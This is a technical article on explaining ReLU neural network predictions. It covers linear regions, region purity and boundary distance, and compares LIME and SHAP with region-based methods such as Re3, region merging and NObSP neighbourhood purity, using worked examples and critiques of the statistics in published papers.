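# Region purity and decision-boundary distance as diagnostics for explaining neural network predictions

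## Decision regions, boundaries and single-example explanations

Region purity and decision-boundary distance measure how a neural network divides the space of possible inputs into classes. Purity is the share of inputs in one region of that space that belong to the same class. Distance is how far an input lies from the nearest point where the network's behaviour changes. Researchers usually compute both over a whole dataset, whereas more familiar tools such as LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time. Some researchers argue that people who rely on these tools miss patterns that purity and distance would reveal.

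A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might take four measurements of an iris flower and return one of three species. A neural network computes a class score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which does not change which class ranks highest. With two classes, a single score is enough, and the network predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is not.

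Each possible input is a point in a space with one axis for each number in the input. The decision region of a class is the set of points that the network assigns to that class. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score or, if the network outputs a single score, where that score is zero. An input's prediction changes only if the input crosses this boundary.

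### ReLU units and activation patterns

Between the input and the scores sit layers of hidden units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds a constant (the bias), and so arrives at a value z, its pre-activation. In the networks that matter here the unit then outputs max(0, z). This is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A positive z passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. The unit is "on" in the one case and "off" in the other. (Authors differ on whether a unit with z exactly zero counts as on. Its output is zero either way.)

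An input's activation pattern is the list of which hidden units are on and which are off for that input. A linear region is the set of all inputs that share a pattern. The activation boundary is the set of inputs at which some hidden unit switches between on and off, and it separates the linear regions.

Decision regions divide the input space by the network's final prediction, and linear regions divide it by the activation pattern of its hidden units. The two divisions generally don't coincide.

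### Why the network is affine on each linear region

A function is affine if it is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A few lines of algebra show that a ReLU network is exactly affine on each linear region, although the network as a whole is not affine.

Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W1, W2 and W3, and bias vectors c1, c2 and c3. For an input x it computes:

- z1 = W1 x + c1, then h1 = max(0, z1)
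- z2 = W2 h1 + c2, then h2 = max(0, z2)
- f = W3 h2 + c3

Every step is affine except the two maxima. Now build a mask for each layer, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Call the masks M1 and M2. Multiplying z1 by M1 keeps the positive entries and wipes out the rest, which is just what the maximum does, so h1 = M1 z1 and likewise h2 = M2 z2. Put these in place of the maxima:

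f(x) = W3 M2 (W2 M1 (W1 x + c1) + c2) + c3

Multiplying out gives f(x) = A x + D, with

- A = W3 M2 W2 M1 W1
- D = W3 M2 W2 M1 c1 + W3 M2 c2 + c3

The masks depend on x, but all inputs in the same linear region share an activation pattern and therefore the same masks, which give the same A and D. A deeper network needs one more mask for each additional layer. Within a region, the scores are exactly affine in x, but the probabilities that softmax computes from them are not.

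In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) used this result to develop OpenBox, a method that rewrites a network as a collection of linear classifiers, one for each linear region. They also proved that each region is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. This is because, once the pattern is fixed, every pre-activation is affine in x, so the condition for each unit to be on or off is a linear inequality, and a set of linear inequalities defines a convex polytope.

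A network with N hidden units has 2^N conceivable on/off patterns, but many of them cannot occur. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy network with two inputs and six hidden units, in which only 22 of the 64 patterns correspond to a region. Data fall into fewer regions still. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in the plane, and the points produced only 266 of about 4.2 million conceivable patterns. Researchers who count linear regions therefore usually count only those that contain points from some dataset, so their counts depend on the data as well as the network.

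### A network small enough to work by hand

Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and three hidden units. The first layer is a1 = max(0, 2·x1) and a2 = max(0, 2·x2). The second layer is a single unit, b = max(0, a1 + a2 − 2). The score is f = b − 1, and the network predicts class A if f is above 0 and class B otherwise.

Three units allow eight patterns. Seven occur:

| a1, a2, b | Where | Score f | Predicted class |
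|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | both inputs positive, x1 + x2 above 1 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3 | A where x1 + x2 is above 1.5, else B |
| on, on, off | both inputs positive, x1 + x2 at most 1 | −1 | B |
| on, off, on | x1 above 1, x2 not positive | 2·x1 − 3 | A where x1 is above 1.5, else B |
| on, off, off | x1 positive and at most 1, x2 not positive | −1 | B |
| off, on, on | x2 above 1, x1 not positive | 2·x2 − 3 | A where x2 is above 1.5, else B |
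| off, on, off | x2 positive and at most 1, x1 not positive | −1 | B |
| off, off, off | neither input positive | −1 | B |

The eighth pattern, with b on and a1 and a2 both off, can't occur because b's pre-activation is −2 when a1 and a2 are off.

The masks reproduce the first row. At the point (1, 1) all three units are on, so both masks let everything through. W1 doubles each input, W2 adds the results, and W3 is 1, which gives A = (2, 2). The biases −2 and −1 add up to D = −3. The score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, class A. At (0.4, 0.4) the unit b is off, so its mask is 0 and the collapse gives A = (0, 0) and D = −1. The network is flat there, so small changes to the inputs don't change the score.

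Where both inputs are positive, unit b switches on at the line x1 + x2 = 1, and the class changes at the line x1 + x2 = 1.5. An input can cross either line without crossing the other. Moving from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6) crosses the activation boundary, which changes the formula for the score but leaves the class as B. Continuing to (1, 1) crosses the decision boundary, so the class changes from B to A under the same formula.

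So two inputs can sit in the same linear region and get different classes. Chu and colleagues saw this in their trained network, where the polytopes that the decision boundary runs through contained points of both classes and the others contained points of only one. In the small network above, the decision boundary runs through the three regions where b is on. It is straight inside each region and bends only where it passes from one into the next.

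Some authors confuse the activation boundary with the decision boundary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes a neuron as "at a decision boundary" when its pre-activation is zero, which is the activation boundary. In the example, this wording would put the decision boundary at x1 + x2 = 1, even though the network predicts class B on both sides of that line.

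### What LIME and SHAP compute

A single-example explanation is an account of one prediction, usually a score for each input feature. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for producing one.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the classifier as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original and keeping only a handful of features. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts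 from a base value, the expected output when no features are known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected output changes. Since the order can matter, each feature's contribution is its average change over all orders. The base value plus the contributions equals the model's actual output.

The small network shows why the order in which features are revealed matters. Let (0, 0) stand for "features unknown", and suppose we want to explain the prediction at (1, 1). The score at (0, 0) is −1. If we reveal x1 first, the score stays at −1, because b has only just reached its threshold. Revealing x2 as well then raises the score by 2, to 1, so we credit the increase to x2. In the opposite order, we credit it to x1. Each feature therefore contributes 1 on average, and adding both contributions to the starting score gives −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, the score at (1, 1).

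Changing the reference point to (0.6, 0.6) makes the contributions 0.8 each, for the same network and input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey choices of this kind, including what an absent feature means, what the method compares the input with, and which altered copies count as nearby. They conclude that every feature-attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them with the scores. LIME's weights depend on where its altered copies fall, which the weights alone do not show. Suppose LIME changes the raw inputs slightly around (1, 1). If every altered copy stays inside the region where all three units are on, the fitted weights are exactly 2 and 2. If the copies spread evenly in all directions and some land where b is off, the weights are lower, because the fit blends a slope of 2 with a slope of 0.

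Even if the scores are correct, a reader who sees "x1 contributes 1, x2 contributes 1" doesn't know how far the inputs could move before this account stops being right. In this example, it holds down to x1 + x2 = 1, if both inputs stay positive. The reader also doesn't know how many other inputs the network handles with the same formula, or whether those inputs share a class. Here they don't, since (0.6, 0.6) falls under the same formula but gets class B. Its two contributions are also positive, at 0.2 each with (0, 0) as the reference.

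Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in the 2016 LIME paper that one explanation gives some idea of a classifier's reliability but is not enough to judge the model as a whole. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) also described the coverage of local linear explanations as unclear, since a LIME explanation does not indicate what its "local region" is. In their example, a sentiment model treats "not" as positive in "This movie is not bad", and a user who applied this to a sentence with "not good" would be wrong.

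An explanation of a single example can still reveal a real problem with a classifier, as one case from the LIME paper shows. A classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right on 94% of held-out examples. LIME's explanation of one post showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Finding out how far the problem reached required a count over the whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues found that "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those are about atheism. The first figure is a coverage (the share of all samples that fall in a group), and the second is a label purity (the share of a group whose true label is the most common one there).

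An explanation of a single prediction can also show where it applies. The 2018 paper proposes explanations called anchors, which are if-then rules such as "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". The method searches for a rule such that the model makes the same prediction on at least 95% of the altered copies the rule applies to. Among such rules, it prefers the one that applies most widely. Failing to show where an explanation applies is therefore a limitation of lists of feature scores more than of single-example explanations in general.

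When A and D are computed for one input, the affine formula from the previous derivation is also a single-example explanation, but an exact one. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) compared feature importances taken from an exact rewriting of the network with those from LIME, SHAP and other common methods. The common methods gave different results, and the differences were larger in more complex cases, though Monke and colleagues caution that "importance" has several meanings and that such a comparison can favour one's own. The on/off pattern also determines the region where the exact formula holds, but it doesn't show which samples fall in that region or how many. Chu and colleagues had the exact formula for every input, yet still called explaining instances one by one "far from" an understanding of the network's overall behaviour.

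### The claim under examination

Barua and colleagues make the strongest recent case for looking at regions. Their method, Re3 (short for ReLU Region Reasoning), computes the masks and the collapsed A and D for each sample, then groups the samples by activation pattern. They applied it to small networks with one to three hidden layers on five tabular datasets, and also to two image datasets. They report how many linear regions the data occupy, how pure some of the regions are, and how far samples lie from the nearest activation boundary. They conclude that examining these quantities uncovers "complex decision-making patterns often missed with isolated examples". They add that the region analysis addresses reviewers' objections to the paper's focus on explaining single samples.

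Purity and distance, as the claim uses them, can each mean two things. Label purity is computed from the true classes, and prediction purity is the same share computed from the classes the network predicts. If ten samples fall in the region of the small network where all three units are on, and seven of them lie above the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, prediction purity is 70%. If nine of the ten belong to class A, label purity is 90%. Activation-boundary distance is the smallest change to the input that moves it into another linear region, and decision-boundary distance is the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Barua and colleagues measure distance to points where a unit switches, so their figures bear on how far an input can move before its region's linear formula stops applying, not on how close its prediction is to changing.

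It is less clear what it means for isolated explanations to miss a pattern. Barua and colleagues compare Re3 with LIME and SHAP by measuring how well the feature rankings agree and how much the explanations vary over 50 random seeds, but neither comparison measures what a person would overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues also never proposed judging a model from one explanation. Their 2016 paper includes a procedure for choosing a small, varied set of examples whose explanations together cover the features the model uses most. Twenty well-chosen explanations might reveal a pattern that no single one contains. To show that region counts, purity and distances add something useful, one would have to compare them with a set like that, which is a much stronger baseline than a single example.

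## Purity of linear regions

Measuring the purity of a network's linear regions takes one pass over a dataset. Run every sample through the network, group the samples by activation pattern so that each group holds the samples of one linear region, and count how many members of each group belong to each class. If the dataset has n samples and a region contains m of them:

- purity of the region = (number of samples in its largest class) / m
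- coverage of the region = m / n
- average purity = the sum, over all regions, of coverage × purity

Average purity weights each region by its number of samples. It simplifies to the sum of the largest class counts across regions, divided by n, the total number of samples. An unweighted average would let a region with one sample count as much as a region with a thousand.

Suppose 20 samples pass through the small three-unit network from the previous section and land in four of its regions:

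| a1, a2, b | Samples | Coverage | True classes | Label purity | Predicted classes | Prediction purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 10 | 50% | 9 A, 1 B | 90% | 7 A, 3 B | 70% |
| on, on, off | 6 | 30% | 1 A, 5 B | 83% | 6 B | 100% |
| off, off, off | 3 | 15% | 3 B | 100% | 3 B | 100% |
| on, off, off | 1 | 5% | 1 A | 100% | 1 B | 100% |

The average label purity is (9 + 5 + 3 + 1) / 20 = 90%, and the average prediction purity is (7 + 6 + 3 + 1) / 20 = 85%. The unweighted average of the four label purities is 93%.

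Prediction purity falls below 100% only where the decision boundary runs between samples that share a region. In the top row, the line x1 + x2 = 1.5 leaves seven samples on one side and three on the other. Label purity does not depend on the predictions, so it is 100% in the bottom row even though the network misclassifies the only sample there.

Average label purity is best understood as the accuracy of a lookup table that assigns each sample the most common true label in its region, regardless of the network's scores. In the example, the table labels 18 of the 20 samples correctly, while the network labels at most 16 correctly.

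Low purity is not necessarily a fault. If every unit in a network is on for every sample, all the samples fall in one region and the network acts as a single linear classifier. With two equally common classes, purity is then 50% even if the network classifies every sample correctly, because the linear formula separates the classes within the region. High purity means that the on/off pattern alone sorts the samples by class.

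Purity also depends on how regions are defined. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions in use. Some define regions by activation patterns, as here, and others by the function the network computes. In the example, the last three rows of the table describe adjacent regions with different activation patterns but the same constant score of −1. Under a function-based definition, they form one region with eight samples of class B and two of class A. Average label purity then drops from 90% to 85%, with no change to the network or the data. Stargalla and colleagues also proved that counting all of a network's regions exactly is intractable under any of the six definitions, even with one hidden layer, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Counting only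 the regions that samples occupy avoids this problem.

### Region counts and purity in Re3

Barua and colleagues applied this procedure with Re3 to three small networks. The first has one hidden layer of 8 units, the second has hidden layers of 8 and 4, and the third has hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4. The researchers trained each network on 80% of the data in each of five tabular datasets and tested it on the rest. Iris has three classes of flower, and Seeds has three classes of wheat kernel. The other datasets have two classes each: standing or walking, according to a phone's motion sensors; diabetes or no diabetes, according to a health survey; and spam or not spam.

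The table shows the number of regions that the training samples occupy and the share of test samples in the largest region. The fourth column shows the average number of training samples per region.

| Dataset (samples, features) | Regions with one, two and three hidden layers | Coverage of largest region, one and three layers | Training samples per region, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (150, 4) | 12, 17, 35 | 47%, 27% | 3.4 |
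| Seeds (210, 7) | 26, 33, 52 | 19%, 17% | 3.2 |
| Phone motion (31,991, 6) | 66, 116, 1,226 | 13%, 4% | 21 |
| Diabetes survey (253,680, 16) | 14, 30, 1,456 | 67%, 5% | 139 |
| Spambase (4,601, 57) | 195, 357, 1,981 | 11%, 4% | 1.9 |

The counts rise with depth everywhere, and Barua and colleagues conclude that deeper networks replace a few simple rules with many specialised ones. But their three networks have 8, 12 and 28 hidden units, so the deeper ones are also bigger. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved an upper bound on the average number of regions in a network with random weights. The bound depends on the number of units and the number of inputs but not on the depth. When they trained networks on images of digits, the number of regions in a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space stayed close to half the square of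 the number of units, whatever the depth. Their result concerns all regions in a part of the input space, whereas Re3 counts only the occupied ones, so it doesn't settle whether depth or size explains the rise in Barua and colleagues' counts. Attributing the rise to depth would require comparing networks of different depths with equal numbers of units.

Barua and colleagues report the coverage of the largest region and the combined coverage of the C largest regions, where C is the number of classes. For the diabetes survey, the two largest regions of the single-layer network cover 88% of the test samples, which Barua and colleagues describe as clustering around the two main classes. Coverage alone can't establish this, because both regions could contain mostly people without diabetes. The regions' purities are also needed, but the body of the paper gives purities only for Iris.

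The paper calls a region pure if all its samples belong to one class. A region with several classes gets the label of its most common class if that class makes up at least 70% of the samples. The paper doesn't specify whether these are true or predicted classes, but it describes the samples from the other classes as misclassified flowers, which is consistent with using true classes.

With two hidden layers, the two largest regions have purities of 90% (mostly the species virginica) and 83% (mostly versicolor). With three hidden layers, the largest region contains only setosa. The next largest, which Barua and colleagues call the confusion zone, mixes versicolor and virginica and is 60% pure.

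These percentages come from very few flowers, since the Iris test set has only 30. Based on the coverage figures, the 90% region must contain ten flowers, nine of them virginica. The 83% region is five out of six, and the 60% region is three out of five. If one more flower in the 60% region had belonged to the more common species there, the region's purity would have been 80% and it would have passed the threshold. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 23% to 88% for three out of five, and about 60% to 98% for nine out of ten.

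The deeper network does not appear to mix the species more overall. If all the other regions are pure, as the descriptions suggest, then two of the 30 flowers fall outside their region's majority in each network, and average purity is 93% in both. The deeper network's two exceptions are in the same small region, so they lower that region's purity more than they would in a larger one.

### Why small regions look pure

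A region with one sample is 100% pure whatever the class of that sample. Larger regions have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the labels are random, so that the regions carry no information about class. With three samples, all three agree a quarter of the time, which gives a purity of 1. Otherwise two of the three agree, which gives 2/3. The expected purity is therefore 1/4 + (3/4)(2/3) = 0.75. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

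| Samples in the region | Expected purity with random labels | Chance of reaching 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 34% |
| 20 | 0.59 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.54 | under 0.01% |

For large regions, expected purity is roughly 0.5 + 0.4/√m, where m is the number of samples in the region. Because this value falls so slowly as m grows, fragmentation (the spreading of samples over so many regions that most hold one or a few) raises purity even when the network has learned nothing. A 70% purity threshold does little to rule out this effect in regions with fewer than about 20 samples.

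Setosa is easy to tell from the other two Iris species, so the regions should be judged by how well they separate versicolor from virginica. If a region contained random members of these two species, at least nine out of ten samples would belong to the same species about 2% of the time, so the 90% region is good evidence of sorting. At least five out of six would belong to the same species about 22% of the time, so the 83% region is weak evidence. The 60% region is no evidence, because 60% is the lowest purity that five samples from two classes can have.

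Unequal class sizes raise the baseline further. If 99% of samples belong to one class, a random region is about 99% pure. The simplest way to allow for both effects is to keep the regions fixed, shuffle the labels among the samples many times, and measure how far the real average purity exceeds the shuffled average. Barua and colleagues don't report such a comparison in the body of their paper. The right baseline for prediction purity is harder to choose, because a network usually gives neighbouring points the same class, and shuffling its predictions destroys that pattern.

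Average purity also has a lower bound that holds for any labels. Each occupied region has at least one sample in its largest class, so if n samples occupy k regions, the largest classes contain at least k samples in total, and average purity is at least k/n. Purity therefore approaches 100% as the number of occupied regions approaches the number of samples.

Barua and colleagues trained networks directly on the 784 pixels of MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions. If they counted over MNIST's usual 10,000 test images, that is nearly one region per image, and average purity would be at least 99.2% even if the labels were random. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, they found between 4,220 and 8,678 regions. They also used convolutional layers to reduce the pixels to 128 features and applied Re3 only to the layers after those.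 This lowered the MNIST count to between 3,227 and 6,623, which is still at most about three images per region on average.

The number of linear regions a network can have depends heavily on its number of inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer splits the input space along a flat surface. With two inputs, these surfaces are lines, and ten lines divide the plane into at most 56 pieces. With ten or more inputs, ten surfaces can divide the space into 1,024 pieces, because each new surface can cut every existing piece in two. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for a single layer with randomly placed surfaces, the number of regions doubles with each added unit until there are as many units as inputs, then grows polynomially. With 784 pixels as inputs, 14 units can therefore create up to 16,384 regions, more than the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set.

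### Single-class regions as a defect

Barua and colleagues treat pure regions as a sign that a network has found coherent rules. Sudjianto and colleagues, however, had earlier regarded regions with a single sample or a single class as a symptom of overfitting and developed a method for removing them.

The Aletheia software lists each occupied region with the number of training samples in it, the mean and standard deviation of their true responses, and the performance of the region's linear formula on both its own samples and the whole training set. For classifiers, the performance measure is AUC, the probability that a model scores a random sample of one class above a random sample of the other (random guessing gives 0.5). If the two classes are coded 0 and 1 and the mean response is p, label purity is the larger of p and 1 − p. A standard deviation of zero means that the region contains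 only one class, so the AUC on its own samples is undefined.

One test case consists of 2,000 points on two noisy concentric circles, with the circle as the class. A network with four hidden layers of 40 units placed the training points in 530 regions. The three largest contain 62, 60 and 52 points, and their mean responses of 0.53, 0.60 and 0.48 correspond to purities of 53%, 60% and 52%. The linear formulas separate the circles fairly well inside these regions, with local AUCs of 0.74, 0.92 and 0.83, although purity alone makes the regions seem no better than a coin toss. The decision boundary runs through them, and much of the network's useful separation of the classes happens there. By contrast, 84.9% of all the regions contain only one class.

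Sudjianto and colleagues consider the linear models of these small regions unreliable. To see why, suppose the region of the small example network with all units on contained only one sample, at (1, 1), of class A. The network's formula 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 3 gives it a score of 1. But so do these:

- 4·x1 − 3, which ignores x2
- −2·x1 + 6·x2 − 3, in which x1 counts against class A
- the constant 1, which ignores both inputs

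The sample is not enough to choose among the four formulas, though each would give a reader a different account of which features matter. More class A samples would help only a little, because any formula that gives them all a high score fits, including a large enough constant. Class B samples at (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) would help more, because the network's formula classifies both correctly, with a score of −0.8, while each of the three alternatives gets at least one wrong. Samples from both classes thus constrain the direction in which the score rises within a region far more than samples from a single class, which hardly constrain it. Because regions share weights, training on samples elsewhere also shapes the formula in a single-class region, but the samples inside provide little check on it.

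Statistical theory leads to the same conclusion. Sudjianto and colleagues compute standard errors for the coefficients with the usual formula for logistic regression, which weights each sample by p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. If all samples belong to one class, fitting pushes every p towards 0 or 1, so the weights approach zero and the standard errors grow without limit.

The formula for a linear region is exact whether the region contains one sample or a thousand, but a region with few samples lacks evidence that the formula reflects a pattern in the data. A reader can use such a region's formula to understand why the network gave a certain score, but shouldn't use it to learn what distinguishes the classes.

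### Merging regions

The method that Sudjianto and colleagues propose combines regions that are close together and have similar formulas. It works as follows:

1. Compute the centre of each region, the average of its training samples.
2. Link each region to its nearest neighbours, starting with 1% of the number of regions and adding more until every region is connected to the rest.
3. Repeatedly merge linked regions with similar coefficients, until K groups remain. A search over values from 1 to 20 chooses K.
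4. Attach any group below a minimum size, such as 30 samples, to the nearest large group.
5. Fit a new linear or logistic model to the samples in each group.

The last step produces a new model that no longer reproduces the network's scores exactly. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether merging loses anything, and Sudjianto and colleagues repeated the test 100 times on each of four datasets.

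The clearest case is a credit dataset from FICO, a credit-scoring company, with 9,871 samples and 35 features. The original network had 7,423 occupied regions for about 7,900 training samples, and 98.2% of those regions were single-class. By the lower bound above, average purity was at least 94%. Merging left 1.55 groups on average, and often just one, which is an ordinary logistic regression. Test AUC was 0.800 before merging and 0.805 after, a difference well within the variation between runs. So a model with one region, and hence the lowest possible purity, could match a partition with nearly perfect purity. The large regions had already suggested this, since six of the ten largest had very similar formulas that performed better on the whole training set than on their own samples.

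On the concentric circles, by contrast, merging to about nine groups lowered the test AUC from 0.917 to 0.872. A circle is hard to approximate with a few straight pieces, and at least some of the small regions that merging removed had helped fit its curve. Calling the small regions redundant, as Sudjianto and colleagues generally do, is too strong for this dataset. Merging also increased the error somewhat on both of their regression datasets.

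Sudjianto and colleagues' last case is a network that predicts mortgage defaults. About 1% of the million loans in the data had defaulted, so a single region containing every loan would have been 99% pure. To make the classes equal, they discarded most of the loans that had not defaulted. The network has ten hidden units, and the training samples occupied 62 regions, of which 14 had a single sample or class. Some of the larger regions were too pure to be explained by chance. In one, 96% of the 320 borrowers had not defaulted, whereas with random labels the larger class would make up about 52%.

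Merging reduced the 62 regions to three:

| Merged region | Samples | Share that defaulted | Label purity | Local AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,602 | 46% | 54% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 747 | 90% | 90% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 219 | 15% | 85% | 0.99 |

The three groups correspond to borrowers of medium, low and high credit quality. Test AUC rose slightly, from 0.832 to 0.839. Average purity after merging is only 59%, because most borrowers fall in the mixed group, where the model ranks borrowers within the region. Here purity is meaningful for two of the groups because each contains hundreds of samples.

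*REALM* (2026) continues this approach, again because the original regions are too many and too small to interpret one by one. It starts from the activation patterns of a trained network and merges the regions into a few "regimes", each a union of regions on which the network is approximately affine. It then fits a simple model to each regime.

### Activation patterns as hash codes

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) shows that there is a simpler explanation than memorisation for nearly every image having its own region. The paper treats the activation pattern, written as a list of ones and zeros, as a hash code, which is a short string computed from a piece of data and used to look it up. It then examines how often two samples share a code.

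They measure the redundancy ratio, (n − k)/n for n samples in k regions. Average purity is at least k/n, or 1 minus this ratio, so it must be near 100% when the ratio is near zero. The ratio was near zero for almost all the networks they trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Very narrow networks were the exception. For networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the ratio fell from near 1 to almost 0 as they added units.

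He and colleagues also found that the ratio on MNIST was almost zero before any training. A network with random weights therefore has nearly perfect purity, although its predictions are no better than guesses. This is the strongest evidence against reading purity on image data as a sign of learning, because a trained network has the same purity.

The redundancy ratio also depends on where the samples lie. When He and colleagues gave trained MNIST networks random points instead of digits, the ratio exceeded 0.8, which means fewer than one region for every five points. They suggest that training shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant ones large. But the random points were also much closer to one another than the digits are, which by itself would make them share regions more often. They were drawn from a ball of radius 1, whereas an image with a hundred bright pixels lies about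 ten units from the origin.

Later work suggests that training may not keep making regions smaller. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) study how densely the edges of linear regions are packed around the data. They add small random noise to the biases, compute the expected amount of edge in a tiny ball around an input relative to the ball's volume, and average this over the data. They wanted to explain a finding by Humayun and colleagues (2024) that, very late in training, the number of regions near the data drops sharply while the network becomes harder to fool with small changes to its inputs. In contrast, He and colleagues had seen the redundancy ratio only fall during training. Both findings can be right, because with high-dimensional inputs the density of edges can fall a long way before two images share a region. But the late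 drop means that region counts, and the purities that follow from them, can depend on when training stops.

Training does change how the patterns relate to one another. One can compare two patterns by their Hamming distance, the number of units on which they differ, as *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) also does. He et al. found that in trained networks, patterns are close together for images of the same class and far apart for images of different classes. They tested this by classifying the patterns alone with the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each pattern the most common label among the patterns closest to it. For five convolutional networks trained on MNIST, accuracy was between 98.6% and 99.5%. The same method did poorly on the patterns of untrained networks, even though those patterns were just as unique.

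They repeated the measurements one layer at a time, in networks with five hidden layers of 40 units trained on CIFAR-10. The first layer alone gave almost every image its own pattern, but those patterns predicted the class poorly. In later layers, more images shared a pattern, and the patterns predicted the class better. The last layer's patterns predicted it about as well as the whole network's patterns did, with fewer distinct groups.

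## Purity of neighbourhoods and clusters

When nearly every sample has a linear region to itself, as on image data, the purity of those regions is close to 100% whatever the network has learned. To get a more informative measurement, researchers have to group samples from different regions together. They describe each sample by a list of numbers or by its activation pattern, choose a distance measure, and group the samples that are close. The resulting purity depends on these choices as well as on the network.

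### Neighbourhood purity

The simplest such group consists of an input's nearest neighbours. Find the K training samples closest to the input, and count how many of them belong to the class that the network predicts for it:

- neighbourhood purity = (number of the K neighbours whose true label is the input's predicted class) / K

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) proposed this score in *NObSP* as part of a method for splitting a network's output into contributions from its parts. Suppose K is 8, the network predicts "camel" for a photograph, and six of the neighbours are camels and two are elephants. Neighbourhood purity is then 6/8 = 0.75. If the network had predicted "elephant" with the same neighbours, it would be 2/8 = 0.25. Label purity is 75% in both cases. Neighbourhood purity therefore measures how well the labels of similar training samples support the prediction.

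The prediction fixes the class in advance, so small groups don't inflate neighbourhood purity the way they inflate label purity. With 200 equally common classes and random labels, expected neighbourhood purity is 0.5% for any K, whereas the label purity of eight samples can never be below 12.5%. A small K does make the score coarse, since with eight neighbours it can take only nine values. A large K limits the score for rare classes, because a class with only 20 training samples can't score above 20/K.

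Caicedo and colleagues take a score near 1 to mean that the training data consistently support the prediction, and a score near 1/C, where C is the number of classes, to mean that the input is highly ambiguous. A score of zero is harder to interpret because it can occur in two situations. The eight neighbours may come from eight different classes, which makes the input hard to classify, or they may all belong to one class other than the predicted one, which clearly contradicts the prediction. A user has to look at the neighbours' labels to tell which is the case.

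### Finding neighbours by contribution

Which samples are neighbours depends on how they are represented. A common representation is the output of the network's last hidden layer, called the raw activations. In the image networks considered here, this is a list of several hundred numbers, one per channel, and each channel responds to some visual pattern. The score of a class is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant.

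NObSP instead describes an image by how much each channel contributes to the score of the predicted class. The idea is that two images should count as close if the network arrives at its predictions for them in a similar way. Estimating a channel's contribution takes a calibration set, for which Caicedo and colleagues used 1,000 to 5,000 images, and four steps:

1. Predict the class score from all the other channels, and keep the part of the score that they can't predict.
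2. Predict the channel itself from the other channels, and again keep the remainder.
3. Fit the remainder of the score to the remainder of the channel, which gives a coefficient.
4. For any image, multiply the channel's value by this coefficient.

The first two steps are there to prevent overlapping channels from getting credit for the same part of the score.

Caicedo and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 200 classes, with a standard image network called ResNet-18. For each of 10,000 validation images, they found the eight nearest of 100,000 training images:

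| Description of each image | Mean purity | Median purity | Mean distance to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.654 | 0.875 | 0.855 |
| NObSP contributions | 0.713 | 1.000 | 0.408 |

A median of 1.0 means that all eight neighbours matched for at least half of the images. The mean increased by about half a neighbour out of eight. Caicedo and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but suggest that contributions capture how the classifier divides the classes, not just how similar the images are.

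A simpler explanation is possible. Each image's contributions use the coefficients of its predicted class, and these differ from class to class, so the image's description contains information about the network's prediction. If the description consisted only of the predicted class, every neighbour of an image predicted to be a camel would be a training image that the network also classifies as a camel. Most of these would really be camels, because the network was trained on them. Nearly every input would then score close to 1, whether or not its own prediction was right.

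This effect could account for the whole improvement. Before measuring distances, Caicedo and colleagues standardise the numbers, which normally means rescaling each channel to the same spread. If all images used the coefficients of a single class, this rescaling would cancel the coefficients and give the same neighbours as raw activations. A fairer baseline would be to search for neighbours by raw activations, but only among training images with the same predicted class as the input.

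It is also unclear which definition of purity the table uses. Caicedo and colleagues attribute the gap between the mean and the median to misclassified images, which have neighbours from the wrongly predicted class. But under their definition, those neighbours match the prediction, which raises the score. Their explanation works only if the reported figures count neighbours that share the image's true class. Nobody can compute that score for a new image, because its true class is unknown.

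### Confident errors with pure neighbourhoods

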